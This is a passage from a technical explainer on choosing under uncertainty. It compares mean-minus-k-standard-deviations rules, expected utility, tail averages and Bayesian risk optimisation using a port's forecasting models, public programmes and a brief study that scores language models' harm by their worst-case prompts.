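The estimate for the wrap-around services is 1.39 with a standard error of 1.11, while the Medicaid estimate is 1.16 with a standard error of 0.04. Job training still gets a small share because independent errors partly cancel. The same effect would help an agency that manages 100 quays. If the two models' errors are independent, using model B at six quays and model A at the rest would raise the mean saving per quay from 8.00 to 8.02 million and lower the standard deviation from 0.500 to 0.485 million.

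The younger group shows that the rule does not always favour precise estimates. Year Up, a job-training programme, has a standard error of only 0.03, but its estimate of 0.43 is too low for the rule to choose it. Splitting the money between Head Start and the Wisconsin grant lowers the estimated benefit per dollar by 20 cents but reduces the standard error from 0.47 to about 0.30.

Chernozhukov and colleagues inferred the standard errors from published intervals and assumed that the programmes' errors were independent. The guarantee covers only sampling error. Different assumptions about children's future earnings, for example, would also change the estimates for early education.

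Much of the case against the wrap-around services does not depend on risk aversion. Suppose a government's prior for every programme is normal, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The posterior mean is then 1.07 for the wrap-around services, 1.16 for Oregon Medicaid and 1.23 for adult job training. A risk-neutral government would therefore also reject the wrap-around services, but it would choose job training. A government would choose Medicaid only if it disliked the remaining uncertainty or wanted to guarantee a result.

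### The link to expected utility

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the rule agrees with expected utility when the decision-maker is risk-averse, holds normal beliefs about the benefits, and can mix the options in any proportions, as with shares of a budget. The choice that maximises expected utility then also maximises the estimate minus $k$ standard errors for some positive $k$. With normal beliefs, expected utility depends only on the mean and the standard deviation, and a risk-averse decision-maker prefers a higher mean and a lower standard deviation. Mixing makes the frontier bend smoothly, so a straight line can touch it at any point the decision-maker might prefer.

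The value of $k$ depends on the beliefs as well as the utility curve. With exponential utility, $k$ is the coefficient of risk aversion times the standard error of the chosen mix. A government that calculated $k$ for one budget could not simply reuse it for another budget with much less precise estimates.

The agreement can fail when there are only a few options. Chernozhukov and colleagues give three policies with estimates of 0, 1 and 2.5 and standard errors of 1, 2 and 3. Someone with exponential utility and a coefficient of 5/8 values them at −0.3125, −0.25 and −0.3125, so the middle one is best. But the rule ranks it at least as high as the first policy only when $k$ is at most 1, and at least as high as the third only when $k$ is at least 1.5, so no $k$ selects it. Likewise, no $k$ selects the port's model D, although it lies on the frontier and was the best choice for the port that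 had promised 6 million to its lenders.

The rule has another justification, which does hold for short lists. Suppose the decision-maker dislikes both regret and being wrong about the benefit, so the loss is the regret plus a multiple of the gap between the estimate and the true benefit. Under normal beliefs, the average gap is proportional to the standard error, so minimising the average loss means choosing the option with the highest estimate minus $k$ standard errors. This loss might suit a port manager who has to explain to a board why a forecast was wrong.

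### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst part of a distribution, such as the worst 5%. The term comes from finance, where value at risk is the cut-off at which that worst part begins. To calculate it from 1,000 samples, the analysts average the 50 lowest savings. For the port's normal posteriors there is also a formula,

$$\mu-\frac{\varphi(z_a)}{a}\,\sigma,$$

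where $a$ is the share, $z_a$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a share $a$ of the probability below it, and $\varphi$ is the height of the curve there. For the worst 5%, the multiple is 0.103/0.05 = 2.06. Model A then scores 8.0 − 2.06 × 0.5 = 6.97 million and model B 8.4 − 2.06 × 2 = 4.27 million.

| Share of worst outcomes | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 6.97 | 4.27 |
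| 25% | 7.36 | 5.86 |
| 50% | 7.60 | 6.80 |
| 90% | 7.90 | 8.01 |
| 100% | 8.00 | 8.40 |

The port should choose model A if it averages over less than about 85% of the outcomes, and model B otherwise.

Unlike the mean minus $k$ standard deviations, a tail average never ranks a dominated option higher. The certain 0 and the even chance of 0 or 10 tie if the average covers the worst 50% of outcomes or less, and the gamble ranks higher if it covers more. They tie because the rule ignores everything above the cut-off, which is its weakness. Model E has a 10% chance of an extra 10 million, but its average over the worst 5% is only 6.99 million, barely above model A's.

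The rule also reacts less extremely to rare disasters than exponential utility does. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collapse that costs 500 million euros, model B's average over the worst 5% falls from 4.27 million to about −5.7 million, while its certainty equivalent at a coefficient of 0.213 was about −460 million. Its fifth percentile would stay at about 5.1 million, so a port that looked only at value at risk would miss the collapse. The tail average would not reflect it either if none of the samples contained it.

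*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the mean, the percentile and the tail average as one family of weighted averages of quantiles. Buchak's theory gives the same family if utility is linear, with the risk function setting the weights. For the average of the worst share $a$ of outcomes, the risk function is zero for probabilities up to $1-a$ and then rises linearly to 1. A port that uses tail averages therefore breaks the independence axiom and can face the problem of abandoned plans.

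### Tail averages over a posterior

*A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and Zhou, 2016) developed this into a general method called Bayesian risk optimisation. For each value of the parameters, the method calculates the average loss from a decision, which gives a posterior distribution of average losses. It then chooses the decision that minimises a measure of that distribution, which can be the mean, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, a percentile or the average of its upper tail. The paper presents the method as a compromise between ignoring uncertainty about the parameters and planning for the worst case.

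Wu and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the percentile and the tail average both come close to the posterior mean plus a fixed multiple of the posterior's spread. (For savings instead of costs, the multiple is subtracted.) This penalty then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. With as few as 20 observations and a 99% level, it can outweigh the mean, so the method mostly picks the decision with the least uncertainty. They leave open how to choose the risk level. They also point out that the mean-variance version is not monotonic, meaning that a higher cost in every case does not always give a higher score, so it can reject a dominating option.

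*Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) shows how to search for the best decision when there are too many options to list, and *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) extends the method to sequences of decisions.

Because the method averages over outcome chance first, it penalises only parameter uncertainty, as the port's exponential curve does. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) applies one risk measure to outcome chance for each parameter value, then another to those results across the posterior. This can reverse the port's choice. Suppose, as before, that savings vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 3 million under model A and 1 million under model B. Averaging savings over the worst 5% of years for each parameter value, and then over the worst 5% of those averages, gives 0.8 million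 for model A and 2.2 million for model B, so the port would choose B.

### Limits on the tail

A tail average can also be used to exclude models instead of scoring them. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 language models. Three language models, two of them also among the 11, scored the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Abhishek and colleagues propose excluding any model whose average score over its worst 5% of prompts exceeds a set limit.

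Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages conceal bad tails, but their main results give only modest support for this. Ranking by the mean and by the worst 5% puts the 11 models in the same order, apart from one pair of neighbours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean harm score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463), while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower on the worst 5% (3.50 against 3.78). The worst 5% is only about 45 prompts, and Abhishek and colleagues found some neighbouring models statistically indistinguishable, so they recommend sorting models into tiers instead of ranking them all. A low score may also reflect a refusal to answer, not a safe and useful answer.

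The port might set a limit that the worst 5% of outcomes must average at least 5.5 million euros. Models A (6.97 million) and D (5.62 million) pass and model B fails, so the port chooses model D, which has the higher mean of the two. Lowering the limit to 4 million would let model B pass. A limit suits a port with a fixed obligation, but it rules out a model that misses by 10,000 euros, however much more that model would save on average.

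### What each rule requires

| Rule | What the port must decide | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-order dominance | That more savings are better | Keeps all four models |
| Second-order dominance | Also that it is risk-averse | Drops model C |
| Mean minus $k$ standard deviations | $k$ | Model B below 0.267, A above |
| Guaranteed lower limit | A confidence level | Model A at 95% |
| Average of the worst outcomes | A share | Model A up to about 85%, B above |
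| Limit on the tail | A share and a minimum | Model A, B or D |
| Exponential utility | A coefficient | Model B below 0.213, A above |

Every rule except the two dominance tests needs a number for the attitude to risk, and some customary values imply far more caution than they seem to. For a normal posterior, subtracting $k$ standard deviations lowers a model's score by as much as exponential utility with a coefficient of $2k/\sigma$. With $k=2$, the coefficient for model B is 2.0 per million euros, more than nine times the switching point. A port with that coefficient would refuse a coin flip that either adds 500,000 euros to its yearly result or subtracts 250,000. Averaging the worst 5% of outcomes is about equally cautious.

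The director's answers gave a coefficient of 0.131. For model B, this corresponds to a $k$ of 0.13, or to averaging the worst 94% of outcomes. A director with that coefficient would accept a coin flip to gain some amount or lose half of it, as long as the possible gain is no more than 7.3 million. Before proposing $k=2$ or a 5% tail, the analysts should ask the director about a few such bets.
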